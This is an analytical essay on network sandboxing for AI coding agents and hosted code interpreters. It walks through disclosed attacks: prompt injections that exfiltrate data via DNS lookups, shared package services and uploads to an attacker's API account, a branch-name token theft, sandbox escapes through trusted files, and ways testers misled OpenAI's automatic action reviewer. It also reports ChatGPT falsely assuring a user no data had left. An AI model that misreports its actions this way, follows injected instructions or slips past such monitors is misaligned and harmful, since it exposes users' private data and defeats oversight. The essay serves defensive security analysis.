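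This order keeps the agent from having hostile text, configured secrets and an open connection at the same time. A README may still mislead the agent, or the new library's tests may be malicious, but by then the container has no configured secrets to steal and no connection for sending the source code out. This protection works even if the agent doesn't recognise the attack. Malicious code can still leave harmful changes in the project, so the developer has to review the result.

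The protection does not cover setup. The malicious Axios releases ran their code when installed, so a setup script that installed one would have run that code while both secrets and the internet were available. Checking packages against recorded hashes would help only with releases the project had already used.

The upgrade task is also hard to split into two phases. Setup installs the packages the project already lists, so an agent that then chooses a newer version cannot download it. The developer could change the list before starting the task, so that setup fetches the newer version, or turn on internet access for the agent.

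For that second option, OpenAI lets developers choose an empty allowlist, a preset list of about 70 domains for common packages, or the whole internet. The preset saves developers from finding each host by trial and error. But it includes several large code hosts where anyone can open an account, so it has the same weakness as the long lists in the CSP study. Developers can also limit requests to the methods that normally only fetch data. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request's address can still carry data, as the image leaks in chat assistants showed.

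The two-phase description predates the new Codex Cloud, which OpenAI released in early October 2026. Tailscale, which makes software for private networks, reports that users can now connect cloud tasks to such a network. Codex can then reach nearly everything on it by default, because many companies leave Tailscale's access rules open. Codex Cloud accepts no incoming connections from the private network. Tailscale recommends labelling the agents' machines and writing separate access rules for them. A company that skips this step gives the agent the kind of internal access that browsers now require public websites to request.

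### What happens when the user turns the network on

On a local machine, one setting controls whether commands have network access, and another controls whether Codex applies a domain policy to that access. The domain policy is off by default.

| Network access | Domain policy | What commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off or on | Nothing |
| On | Off | Any host, directly |
| On | On | Only the hosts the policy allows |

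A developer who changes only the first setting goes from no network access to full access. Likewise, a permission profile that enables the network without domain rules gets full access. The slides from UT Austin show how easily this happens. Their sample configuration turns the network on, with the comment that installs fail without it, and sets no domain policy. Students who copy it keep the limit on writing but lose the network block that protected everything Codex can read.

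OpenAI could avoid this by starting the domain policy automatically whenever a user turns on the network. The policy has sensible defaults. It allows no outside hosts when its list is empty, which Claude Code's sandbox library failed to enforce in 2025. A rule that blocks a host always overrides one that allows it.

The policy also blocks loopback and private addresses, even if an allowed name resolves to one. This is stricter than Claude Code's proxy, which still connects to allowed names on a private network. Developers who use an internal package registry will have to loosen the rule, but they can allow a single local address without opening the rest.

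To enforce the rule, Codex looks up each host name before allowing it and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address. OpenAI calls this a "best-effort" check that reduces the risk of DNS rebinding without eliminating it. Full protection would require Codex to pin the address it checked, as Ghosh's sandbox does. Chrome's local network check also avoids this weakness. OpenAI advises users who expect hostile DNS to add a lower-level network control, which few individual developers will do.

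### Automatic review

Codex sends approval requests to the user by default. In April 2026 OpenAI added an option to send them to a second Codex agent instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that frequent requests had pushed people toward worse habits, such as giving Codex full access. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had told Codex to allow every command that began with the word "python", which can run almost anything. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals.

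The reviewer receives the conversation, the agent's tool calls and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It checks for theft of data or credentials, lasting damage to security settings, and destructive actions. If the review itself fails or times out, the action does not run. After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to reach the same result by another route. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn, which limits how long a misled agent can keep trying.

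Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Codex stayed within the sandbox in 9,280 of them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Overall, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

An approval rate of 99% could mean that nearly all requests are harmless or that the reviewer is lenient, so the tests on dangerous actions matter more. The reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections meant to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.3% of cases in which the agent was overeager. Anthropic's estimate for its own classifier comes from a different test, so comparing it with these results does not show which product is safer.

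Fixed test cases are also weak evidence of how the reviewer would perform against an attacker who adapts. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such a system to give firm guarantees. Actions inside the sandbox never go to the reviewer, so if a user has turned on unrestricted network access, code can send data out without review.

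OpenAI advises users who get too many requests to adjust the sandbox first, such as by adding a writable directory or allowing one precise command. This order is better because a narrow rule works the same way every time, while the reviewer's judgement may vary. A separate OpenAI guide from September, for self-hosted environments, combines automatic review with restricted network access and limits writing to the workspace.

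### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) published its internal Codex settings in May. Administrators set limits that staff cannot override, including a ban on full access to the machine. Search returns only cached results. The sample network policy allows a Microsoft login host and OpenAI's own subdomains, blocks a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store. Staff use automatic review, and the security team collects logs of prompts, approvals and network decisions to investigate unusual behavior.

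OpenAI's network policy for staff is a good model for other companies because it gives developers a working connection without opening the whole internet. Other settings in the sample are looser than the public defaults. Codex can write to the whole development folder instead of one project, and it can contact local services. In its public documentation, OpenAI reserves the local services setting for users who deliberately want wider local access, and suggests allowing a single address when one is enough.

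Some everyday commands, such as listing proposed code changes on GitHub, also run outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI probably accepts these exceptions because its security team watches the logs. A small company without such a team would do better to keep the defaults.

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who build their own agent services keep external credentials out of the environment, as Ghosh's sandbox and Claude Code's credential masking do. It warns that moving a secret from a secure store into the environment still exposes it to the agent's code.

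### A branch name that exposed tokens

In March 2026 the security company BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in the cloud version of Codex. To prepare a task, Codex copied the project from GitHub into a container, using a token that gave it access to the user's account. Codex did not properly check the name of the branch (a parallel version of the project) that the user had selected, so text in that name could run as a command inside the container and send the token to an outsider.

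SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* notes that the tokens expired quickly, but an attacker could have automated the theft and reached many users of a shared project. SC Media's *OpenAI fixes Codex flaw that could lead to GitHub token theft* reports that a related attack on Codex's code reviews exposed a second type of GitHub token. BeyondTrust reported the problem in December 2025. OpenAI rated it critical, made its first fixes within a week and completed the main repair in January 2026. According to TechRadar's *'Not just development tools'*, OpenAI improved its input checks, stopped the shell from interpreting such text, and tightened its controls on tokens.

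Keeping the agent phase offline could not have prevented this theft, because the flaw was in the preparation phase, when Codex needed both a credential and a connection. The cause was an ordinary programming error in the same family as SQL injection. A token that could only read one repository would have let the attacker do far less harm.

In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described how a prompt injection and a sandbox escape in one of Codex's GitHub workflows could have been steps toward a tampered Codex release.

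### Files that programs outside the sandbox trusted

The token flaw affected one product, but in July 2026 Pillar Security published seven findings across four: Codex, the code editor Cursor, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that the agent rarely had to break the sandbox itself. Usually it wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a program outside the sandbox later ran the file or acted on its contents.

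| Product | What the design trusted | Response that Pillar lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A Python program inside the project, which an editor extension ran | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings stored in a directory with an unexpected name | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks in the project's settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | A task file that the editor later ran by itself | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
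| Antigravity | macOS rules that allowed whatever they did not specifically block | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex | A Git command whose name looked harmless | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox | Fixed |

Google considered the Antigravity problems difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or persuade them to trust a repository containing a prompt injection. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google then moved on. Google's reasoning understates the risk, because developers trust repositories every day without reading every file, and a sandbox is supposed to protect them when that trust is misplaced.

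Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines, so it has an interest in presenting sandboxes as insufficient, but the vendors' fixes confirm most of the individual findings. The underlying mistake is that an editor extension that runs a program from the project is built on the assumption that the developer put it there, which no longer holds once an agent can write to the project. Chromium's designers avoided this mistake when they made the browser process treat its renderers as untrusted.

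The Codex findings had other causes. Codex approved commands by name, although a Git command's options can change what it does. Cohen and colleagues recommend judging the complete command, including its arguments and the settings it will load. Fixing the Docker problem, which Claude Code's documentation also warns about, required limiting which local services the sandbox can contact. Codex's domain policy now blocks such connections unless the user specifically allows them.

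### What read-only paths can protect

When a dangerous file is in a known place, the simplest defence is to make it read-only. Codex does this for three directories in the workspace and everything inside them: `.git`, which holds the project's history and Git's settings, and `.codex` and `.agents`, which hold instructions and settings for agents. If `.git` is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex also protects that directory. This matters because one of the Cursor flaws arose from protecting Git's settings only under their usual name.

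Because `.git` is protected, the agent needs approval for the routine step of recording a change in the project's history. Claude Code's longer list of protected paths causes similar interruptions. Codex's documented defaults do not mention editor settings, which Claude Code's list includes, but users can add them in a permission profile. The documented protection for `.codex` and `.agents` applies only where those directories exist. Anthropic's missing settings file showed why a sandbox should reserve such names in advance.

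No list of paths can cover every file that another program might run. The agent has to edit build scripts and tests as part of its work, and the developer may later run them with full access. OpenAI warns that such files can execute outside the original sandbox. In the upgrade task, a hostile library could change a test during the agent's offline run so that it does harm when the developer runs it on a connected machine. The developer can prevent this by reviewing the changes first or by running the tests in the sandbox.

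Cohen and colleagues propose that helper programs, such as editor extensions, follow the same restrictions as the agent when they run code from the project, and that the agent ask before creating anything that will run automatically. The first proposal is stronger because it still works if a file is missing from the list. It is harder to adopt, since extensions come from many developers and some need the user's full access to work.

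## Hosted code interpreters described as having no network

A hosted code interpreter has less to protect than a local sandbox, which must block access to most of the computer it runs on. When an analyst uploads a spreadsheet to a chatbot and asks for average sales by region, the model writes a short program and the service runs it on the vendor's machines, which never held the analyst's SSH keys or other files. The program can reach the uploaded file, the packages the vendor installed and, in some business services, the parts of the customer's cloud account that an administrator opened to it.

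A code interpreter doesn't need a network to average a column, so the vendor can reasonably switch it off. OpenAI told customers that ChatGPT's data analysis environment could not make direct outgoing requests, according to Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026). BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) records that Amazon Web Services (AWS) advertised the "Sandbox" mode of AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for companies' own agents, as "complete isolation with no external access". In both services, code could still send data out through DNS.

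### Blocked connections, open lookups

Both vendors blocked ordinary connections but left the code with access to a resolver, the service that looks up host names in DNS.

When a DNS resolver doesn't know an address, it forwards the query to a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns the domain therefore receives the query and writes the reply. Hostile code could send data out in its queries and receive instructions in the replies without connecting to the attacker's machine. The resolver was a confused deputy because it used its network access on behalf of code that had none.

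A vendor that tests its sandbox only by trying to load a web page will miss this error and conclude that the network is off. In BeyondTrust's first experiment, the connection failed, as AWS had promised, and only the researchers' own server showed that the DNS lookup had arrived. To catch the error, the test also needs a DNS server outside the sandbox that records the lookups it receives.

Browser designers had made the same mistake, first in HotJava's "no network access" mode and later with DNS prefetching under CSP.

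### AgentCore's network modes

AgentCore runs each interpreter session in a Firecracker virtual machine. BeyondTrust praised this isolation, which is stronger than some competitors offer, but it did not prevent DNS lookups.

A customer who creates an interpreter chooses one of three network modes.

| Mode | What AWS intends it to reach |
|---|---|
| Public | The whole internet |
| Sandbox | Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service |
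| VPC | Whatever the customer's own private network in AWS allows |

AWS's *CodeInterpreterNetworkConfiguration* lists the network mode as a required setting, so these interpreters have no default mode. Requiring a choice is better than defaulting to the open internet. But developers copy examples, and every code sample in AWS's *Creating an AgentCore Code Interpreter* selects Public. The samples should select Sandbox, so that developers get internet access only if they choose it.

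AWS also supplies a ready-made interpreter, and its *Resource management* describes the interpreter's configuration as having "the most restrictive options", which is the right default for people who don't want to configure anything.

### From the report to the fix

BeyondTrust's timeline covers seven and a half months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the open lookups |
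| 4 September | AWS reproduces the problem |
| 22 October | AWS acknowledges the impact after a fuller demonstration |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a first fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled the fix back |
| 23 December | AWS decides to change the documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closes the path |

AWS attributed the rollback to "other factors" and said it was working on a more robust solution. On the same day, it received a second report of the weakness from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Five weeks later AWS gave up on a fix and changed its description of Sandbox mode from "no external access" to "limited external network access".

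Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that AWS considered the behavior intended. AWS had nevertheless given the problem a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with that position. The new wording helped only customers who read it before choosing a mode. Those who had already chosen Sandbox because of the old wording remained exposed until April unless they changed their own configuration. AWS fixed the problem a month after BeyondTrust published, so publicity may have changed its priorities.

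### S3 needed only a few names

AWS said publicly that it had enabled DNS "to support successful execution of S3 operations". BeyondTrust reports that customers had insisted on reaching S3 from Sandbox mode, so the need was real. But that need justified looking up only the names S3 uses, and Sandbox mode would look up any name on the internet.

AWS's eventual fix shows that it could have made the narrower choice from the start. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, describes tests of all three modes on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, code could look up the four AWS services that Gebala tried, but not Google or GitHub, and it could connect only to S3. Customers kept their storage and lost the unwanted path. (Gebala believes AWS had already tightened the mode when Unit 42 published on 7 April, but tests made on 26 April can't establish that, and BeyondTrust's date is more reliable.)

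In Infosecurity Magazine, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, concluded from the flaw that "perimeter controls are architecturally insufficient" for agents that run code. The April fix is evidence against such a broad conclusion, because AWS closed the gap in its perimeter without redesigning the service.

Sandbox mode still allows access to one large host, S3. Because S3 stores files for many AWS customers, it has the same weakness as a public code host on an allowlist. Gebala points out that hostile code might be able to copy data to an attacker's S3 storage if the interpreter's permissions allowed it, although the tests did not cover this. The customer therefore has to restrict those permissions.

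### A default role that opened the whole account

Those permissions come from a role, a set of rights in the customer's AWS account that a program can use, and the customer chooses the role for each interpreter. If the role could read only one folder of sales figures, the open lookups could have exposed that folder and whatever the user uploaded, while a broader role would have put much more at risk.

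AWS offered a starter toolkit that created roles automatically. BeyondTrust found that the toolkit's default role could read every S3 storage area in the account and had full access to DynamoDB, which holds databases, and Secrets Manager, which holds passwords and keys. In a demonstration with invented data, BeyondTrust used the open lookups to retrieve customer records, service keys and revenue figures from S3.

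The toolkit did not require anyone to give this role to a code interpreter, but AgentCore lets the same role be used for the interpreter, the runtime that hosts the agent, and the gateway that connects the agent to other tools. A gateway may need a stored password, but an interpreter doesn't need one to average a column. BeyondTrust also found published interpreter examples that used the broad role, so some customers probably copied it.

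In a second article, Unit 42 reported that the toolkit's role let a compromised agent read other agents' stored conversations and run code in any interpreter in the account, using that interpreter's permissions. The agent could also download container images, which may include source code, for other agents and unrelated programs. A customer with one agent for public questions and another for payroll would have had little separation between them, even if each ran in its own virtual machine.

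AWS told Unit 42 that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. A warning does little to fix an unsafe default, because the developers who most need it accepted the default to avoid reading about permissions. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now directs toolkit users to a successor, the AgentCore command-line tool, but AWS warns that this tool also creates broad policies meant for development and testing. AWS could instead have the tool create a role limited to the new agent's own resources and require the developer to add any others by name.

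The misleading description of Sandbox mode may have made the role problem worse. Unit 42 argues that customers who trust a promise of isolation attach more powerful roles than they would to an interpreter with internet access. It gives no figures for this, but the customers' choice would have been sensible, because letting code read sensitive data is much less risky if the code has no way to send it out.

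Unit 42 also showed that code in the interpreter could read the temporary credentials for its role. An attacker could have sent those out as well, then used them without the interpreter. Claude Code's credential masking is one way to avoid this.

### What VPC mode leaves to the customer

While the lookups remained open, AWS advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which places the interpreter in the customer's private network. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC*, an interpreter in this mode has no internet access by default. The customer chooses which parts of the network the interpreter joins, sets the firewall rules, and decides which AWS services it can reach through private connections.

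A customer can easily allow more network access than intended. AWS's setup steps for a code interpreter recommend connecting it to parts of the network that have a NAT gateway, which lets private machines make outgoing internet connections. This suits an interpreter that has to fetch public data, but it defeats the main purpose of choosing the mode if the interpreter handles confidential files.

Gebala set up a private network with no route to the internet and found that code in the interpreter could still look up outside names through DNS. The network's standard resolver belongs to AWS and can send queries to the internet even when the customer's network can't. Gebala didn't test whether data could leave this way, but the interpreter had the same kind of DNS access that had made Sandbox mode unsafe.

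The remedy is a DNS firewall, which AWS sells separately, restricting which names the resolver will look up. Gebala added one that allowed only AWS's names and repeated the test. Lookups of outside names failed, and the AWS services continued to work. The basic firewall costs only $0.60 per million lookups, but customers have to know that they need it.

| Configuration, as tested on 26 April 2026 | Outgoing connections | Lookups of outside names |
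|---|---|---|
| Public | Any host | Allowed |
| Sandbox | S3 only | Blocked |
| VPC with no internet route or DNS firewall | Private connections the customer has set up | Allowed |
| The same VPC with a DNS firewall | Private connections the customer has set up | Blocked unless listed |

A company that followed the advice to move to VPC mode in March but did not add the firewall therefore had, from mid-April, weaker protection against DNS leaks than if it had stayed in Sandbox mode. AWS had mentioned the firewall, so its advice was correct, but the safe result depended on adding the firewall as well as switching modes.

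AWS's automatic compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, doesn't catch the omission. It marks interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode as non-compliant but passes those in VPC mode, whatever their DNS settings. It also covers only interpreters that customers create, so a security team has to look for uses of AWS's ready-made interpreter separately. A more useful check would test whether outside DNS lookups succeed, rather than just which mode is set.

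VPC mode is still the better choice for companies that need private databases or their own monitoring and that have someone to maintain the network. The repaired Sandbox mode with a narrow role is probably safer for a small team that only needs files from S3, because there is less to configure.

### ChatGPT said that no data had left

ChatGPT's data analysis environment had the same open path, but it put individuals' conversations at risk rather than companies' cloud accounts. OpenAI had protected the more obvious routes. It restricted ChatGPT's web search to keep private chat content out of its requests. Before a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured with instructions, files and connections) sent data to another company's service, the user saw the destination and the data and could refuse.

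Check Point Research found that DNS lookups bypassed all of this. An attack could begin with a prompt the user copied from a website, perhaps one advertised as a way to unlock paid features. After that, each new message could leak information, including the contents of uploaded files. An attacker could also put the instructions in a custom GPT, so the user only had to open it and start talking.

The researchers demonstrated the second version with a GPT that posed as a personal doctor. A user uploaded lab results that included the patient's name and asked for an interpretation. ChatGPT gave a medical assessment, while the researchers' server received both the patient's identity and the assessment. The assessment may have been the more valuable part, because an attacker could have understood it without reading the original document.

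When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said that it had not and that the file was in a secure internal location. Check Point Research attributes the missing warnings to the model's assumption that the environment could not send data out, and the denial probably had the same cause. The model was in effect repeating the vendor's description of the sandbox, so its answer was not evidence that the sandbox worked. To find out what left the environment, a user needs a traffic log kept by a program outside it.

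The approval prompts failed for a related reason. OpenAI's system prompted the user when it detected that data was about to leave, but it treated a lookup as normal operation. The path worked in both directions, so someone outside could also run commands in the container without involving the model. Those commands and their results never appeared in the conversation, where the model's safety checks might have applied.

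OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already found the underlying problem itself. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March. Unlike AWS's customers, ChatGPT's users were protected before the details became public, without having to change any settings.

### A package service shared between accounts

In September 2026 Check Point Research published another finding about ChatGPT's containers. This time data moved from one customer's container to another's without an outside server.

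Code sometimes needs a package that its container doesn't have, but giving every container internet access to download packages would be dangerous. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that OpenAI instead supplied packages through an internal service running Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software. The path began with this service, which containers of different accounts could all contact even though they could not contact one another.

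The service also let containers attach notes to the items it stored. Any container could read another's notes, even if the two belonged to different accounts. The researchers compared this to a "shared clipboard". Two accounts could use it to exchange data while every rule against direct contact between containers remained in force.

To get a stranger's data through the clipboard, an attacker also had to get an instruction into the victim's session. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim could paste a malicious prompt, continue a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT with the instruction in its configuration. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it and carried out a task the attacker had left in the package service.

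The hidden task ran with the victim's permissions. In the demonstration, ChatGPT retrieved email data from a connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible clue was a label beside the answer, which appeared after ChatGPT had read the data. A user who noticed the label would have been too late to prevent the theft.

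OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service, and the path no longer worked when Check Point Research finished its report. According to medianet, the researchers also linked the service to later activity that led to a compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI had addressed a simpler separation problem two years earlier, in May 2024. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes how all the custom GPTs that one person used shared a single container, so each could read and overwrite files the person had given to the others. That flaw mixed one user's data, whereas the package service connected unrelated users.

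### Two failures that need different repairs

The DNS cases and the package service could both let a stranger read private data, but they need different fixes. DNS gave code a path to the internet, which the vendor can close by refusing lookups or by answering only for names the code is allowed to contact. Neither measure would have affected the package service, which was inside OpenAI's own network and which the containers were allowed to use.

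The package service failed because accounts shared data that they could change. A separate virtual machine for each customer, which Site Isolation's history supports, would not have helped if every machine could write to the same service. OpenAI could have given each account its own instance, but this would be expensive with so many users. A cheaper design would put a small program in front of the service to accept download requests and refuse everything else. Containers could still fetch packages, which doesn't require them to exchange data with one another.

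Limiting connected apps would also reduce the damage. eSecurity Planet recommends OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app performs an action. This could have exposed the hidden Gmail request to a careful user, but it would not have protected files already in the conversation.

Companies that build their own sandboxes can make the same mistake with an internal package mirror, which is otherwise a good way to keep the upgrade task off the internet. If one project's sandbox can attach a comment or label to the mirror that another project's sandbox can read, the mirror connects the two sandboxes. The mirror should accept changes only from the people or programs that maintain it.

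## Hosted sandboxes that allow chosen hosts or the whole internet

Many hosted sandboxes allow network access. A company that builds an agent for its customers may rent sandboxes from E2B or Vercel, and its agent may need to install packages or call outside services. Other sandboxes are part of a finished product, such as Anthropic's Claude or GitHub's Copilot. Default network access varies widely among these sandboxes.

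| Sandbox | Default network access |
|---|---|
| E2B | The whole internet |
| Vercel Sandbox | The whole internet |
| Claude's chat service, personal plans | Approved hosts, mainly package managers |
| Claude's chat service, Enterprise plan | None |
| Code execution through Claude's API | None |
| Claude Code on the web | About 200 listed domains, plus GitHub through its own proxy |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package sources |

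### Open until the customer closes it

E2B gives every sandbox outgoing internet access unless the customer disables or restricts it. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* also lists unrestricted access as the default, although the company has published an article called *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

These vendors can't know what a customer's code will need, and a new sandbox contains no private data. As long as that is true, open access is about as tolerable as letting a web page send requests. It stops being true once the customer adds a private repository or a token, but the default does not change. Both vendors could instead require customers to choose a network mode, as AWS does for AgentCore, which would take one line of code.

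Docker, whose sandbox runs on developers' own machines, has gone further and changed its default from allowing every destination to allowing none. Accounts created before the change keep the old default, which avoids breaking existing projects but leaves those customers less protected.

Restricting the network can still leave gaps. When an E2B customer adds a domain to the allowlist, E2B also allows all traffic to Google's public DNS resolver so that programs can look up the name, even if the customer has blocked the resolver's address. Code in the sandbox could therefore send data out in its lookups, as it could in AgentCore's Sandbox mode before April 2026. E2B documents the gap and lets customers close it, but they must then enter the IP addresses for the allowed names themselves. E2B already connects to allowed hosts on the sandbox's behalf, so it could probably answer those lookups itself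 and block the resolver by default.

Vercel handles DNS better. Its strictest mode blocks lookups as well as connections, and an empty policy has the same effect. But a policy that allows only address ranges leaves DNS unrestricted, even if every range is private. A customer who thinks such a policy limits the sandbox to the company's internal network has left a path to the internet through DNS.

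Like Claude Code's proxy, both firewalls usually check only the host name that a program supplies, so the program may be able to name an allowed site but reach a different one on the same servers. Vercel recommends listing hosts that serve a single purpose. This is good advice, but it rules out many of the large services that agents use.

### Lists chosen by the vendor

Claude's chat service can run code to analyse data or produce documents. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, people on personal plans get network access for installing packages, while Enterprise organisations start with the network off. The document is inconsistent about Team plans, giving the default as off in one passage and as on for package managers in another, so an organisation's owner should check the setting. Code run through Claude's API runs in a container with no internet access.

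Personal users have the looser default even though they are the least likely to have a security team. Anthropic advises them to watch Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly, but an upload may finish before they notice. Anthropic recommends that cautious organisations start with the network off. This would suit most personal users too, because Claude can still make spreadsheets and presentations with the packages already installed. Data can still leave through connected apps when the sandbox's network is off, so those apps need separate limits.

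Claude Code on the web runs each session in a new virtual machine with a copy of the developer's repository. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* calls the default network level "Trusted" and lists about 200 entries for it, nearly three times as many as Codex's preset list. The list includes all the subdomains that Amazon and Google use for their cloud services, which anyone can sign up for, and several monitoring services that exist to receive data from customers. In the CSP study, long lists were the easiest to bypass.

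With these defaults, the agent could complete the upgrade task without asking for more access, but the new library's tests could also send the company's source code to a stranger's cloud storage. The developer can instead choose a custom list or the "None" level, but even "None" allows connections to Anthropic's API, GitHub and any connected apps.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which works on repositories in GitHub's infrastructure, has a firewall that is on by default. GitHub always allows the hosts that Copilot needs to work with GitHub, and a recommended list adds package registries, container registries and operating-system downloads. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot reports the address and the command in the pull request, so the developer reviewing the proposed code change also sees the warning.

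The firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, not setup steps or MCP servers, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that an organisation can lock the firewall and the list for all its repositories. By default, each repository's administrators still decide, so one of them can turn the firewall off to fix a failing build. An organisation with private code should lock the firewall on.

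### Files sent to another Anthropic account

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that one entry on the chat service's default list, the host for Anthropic's API, allowed data theft. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that the list included this host even though the setting was called "Package managers only". The API can store files, and the key sent with each request determines whose account receives them. The sandbox did not check whether the key belonged to the user.

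A prompt injection could therefore make Claude upload private data to the attacker's account. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document, and Claude sent the user's latest conversation to someone else. An attacker could take several files of up to 30 MB each. Claude refused some versions of the attack, but its refusals depended on the document's wording, so they can't replace a network rule.

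Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling the flaw a model safety issue outside the scope of its reporting programme. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports were in scope and blamed a process error. Its first answer was wrong because a check on the account would have stopped the upload no matter how the model behaved.

Anthropic had not fixed the flaw when it released Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, eleven weeks later. Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer and could read a folder the user chose. Two days after the release, on 14 January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same upload worked there. A user connected a folder of confidential property records and added a document with hidden instructions. Claude then sent a loan estimate, including parts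 of social security numbers, to another account without asking for approval.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records in another test. Anthropic had told Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor agreed with Simon Willison that it was unfair to ask this of people who don't program. They could not have been expected to recognise an upload to Anthropic's own service as suspicious.

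*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic later explained that a proxy in the virtual machine now passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued for that machine's session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make the API fetch something from another server.

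Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers. However, an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might bypass the proxy, and the outer allowlist would still permit the API host. A separate host name that accepted only Cowork's session tokens would let Anthropic check the account on its own servers.

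Cowork has since switched to running in the cloud by default, according to TechRadar. Anthropic says these cloud sessions cannot reach private network addresses and can open local files only in folders the user has connected. These limits protect the rest of the user's computer, but the session still has to check which account receives an upload. Claude Code on the web needs the same check because its default list of allowed hosts includes the API host.

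### An approved server that contacted another server

On 12 October 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that code in the sandbox could lead an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass data to it. The attack did not depend on a second account at the approved service. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server, so only permitted traffic passed through Vercel's firewall.

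The flaw mattered to customers who had restricted the network, because the default policy already lets code contact any server. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. The flaw appeared to be old.

AIR's chief technology officer, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to The Record's request for comment, and it does not appear to have announced a fix by early December. The flaw is hard to fix because the approved servers usually belong to other companies. Until there is a fix, customers with sensitive data should use Vercel's "deny-all" mode whenever the code does not need a connection.

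Vercel had already warned, when it offered hackers $1 million to break its sandbox, that an agent needs only "one network path the security model failed to account for". The customer's allowlist can contain such a path even if the virtual machine and firewall work as designed.

### What the host name leaves out

Both flaws turned a trusted program into a confused deputy. In AIR's case, the deputy was the approved server, which contacted the attacker on behalf of code that could not do so itself. In Anthropic's case, it was the egress proxy, which was allowed to carry requests to the API so that Claude could work. The attacker used that permission to receive another person's files.

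The attacker's key was valid, so the API correctly accepted files for the attacker's account. The attacker had no permission to take files out of the sandbox, but the proxy supplied that permission because it checked the host and not the account. Hardy's compiler failed in a similar way.

An allowlist entry is therefore safe only if the customer can also answer whose account the request will use and what the host will do with the request. These answers may change after the customer adds the entry, for instance when the service introduces file storage. GitLab (2026) argues that the reach of these lists will matter more as models get better at finding and combining flaws.

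### Limiting paths and methods

One fix is to allow only part of a host. Docker lets customers write rules for a web request's method, path and query parameters. Copilot's custom allowlist can allow only one path on a host and everything below it. In the upgrade task, such rules could let the agent download packages from the registry but not publish any.

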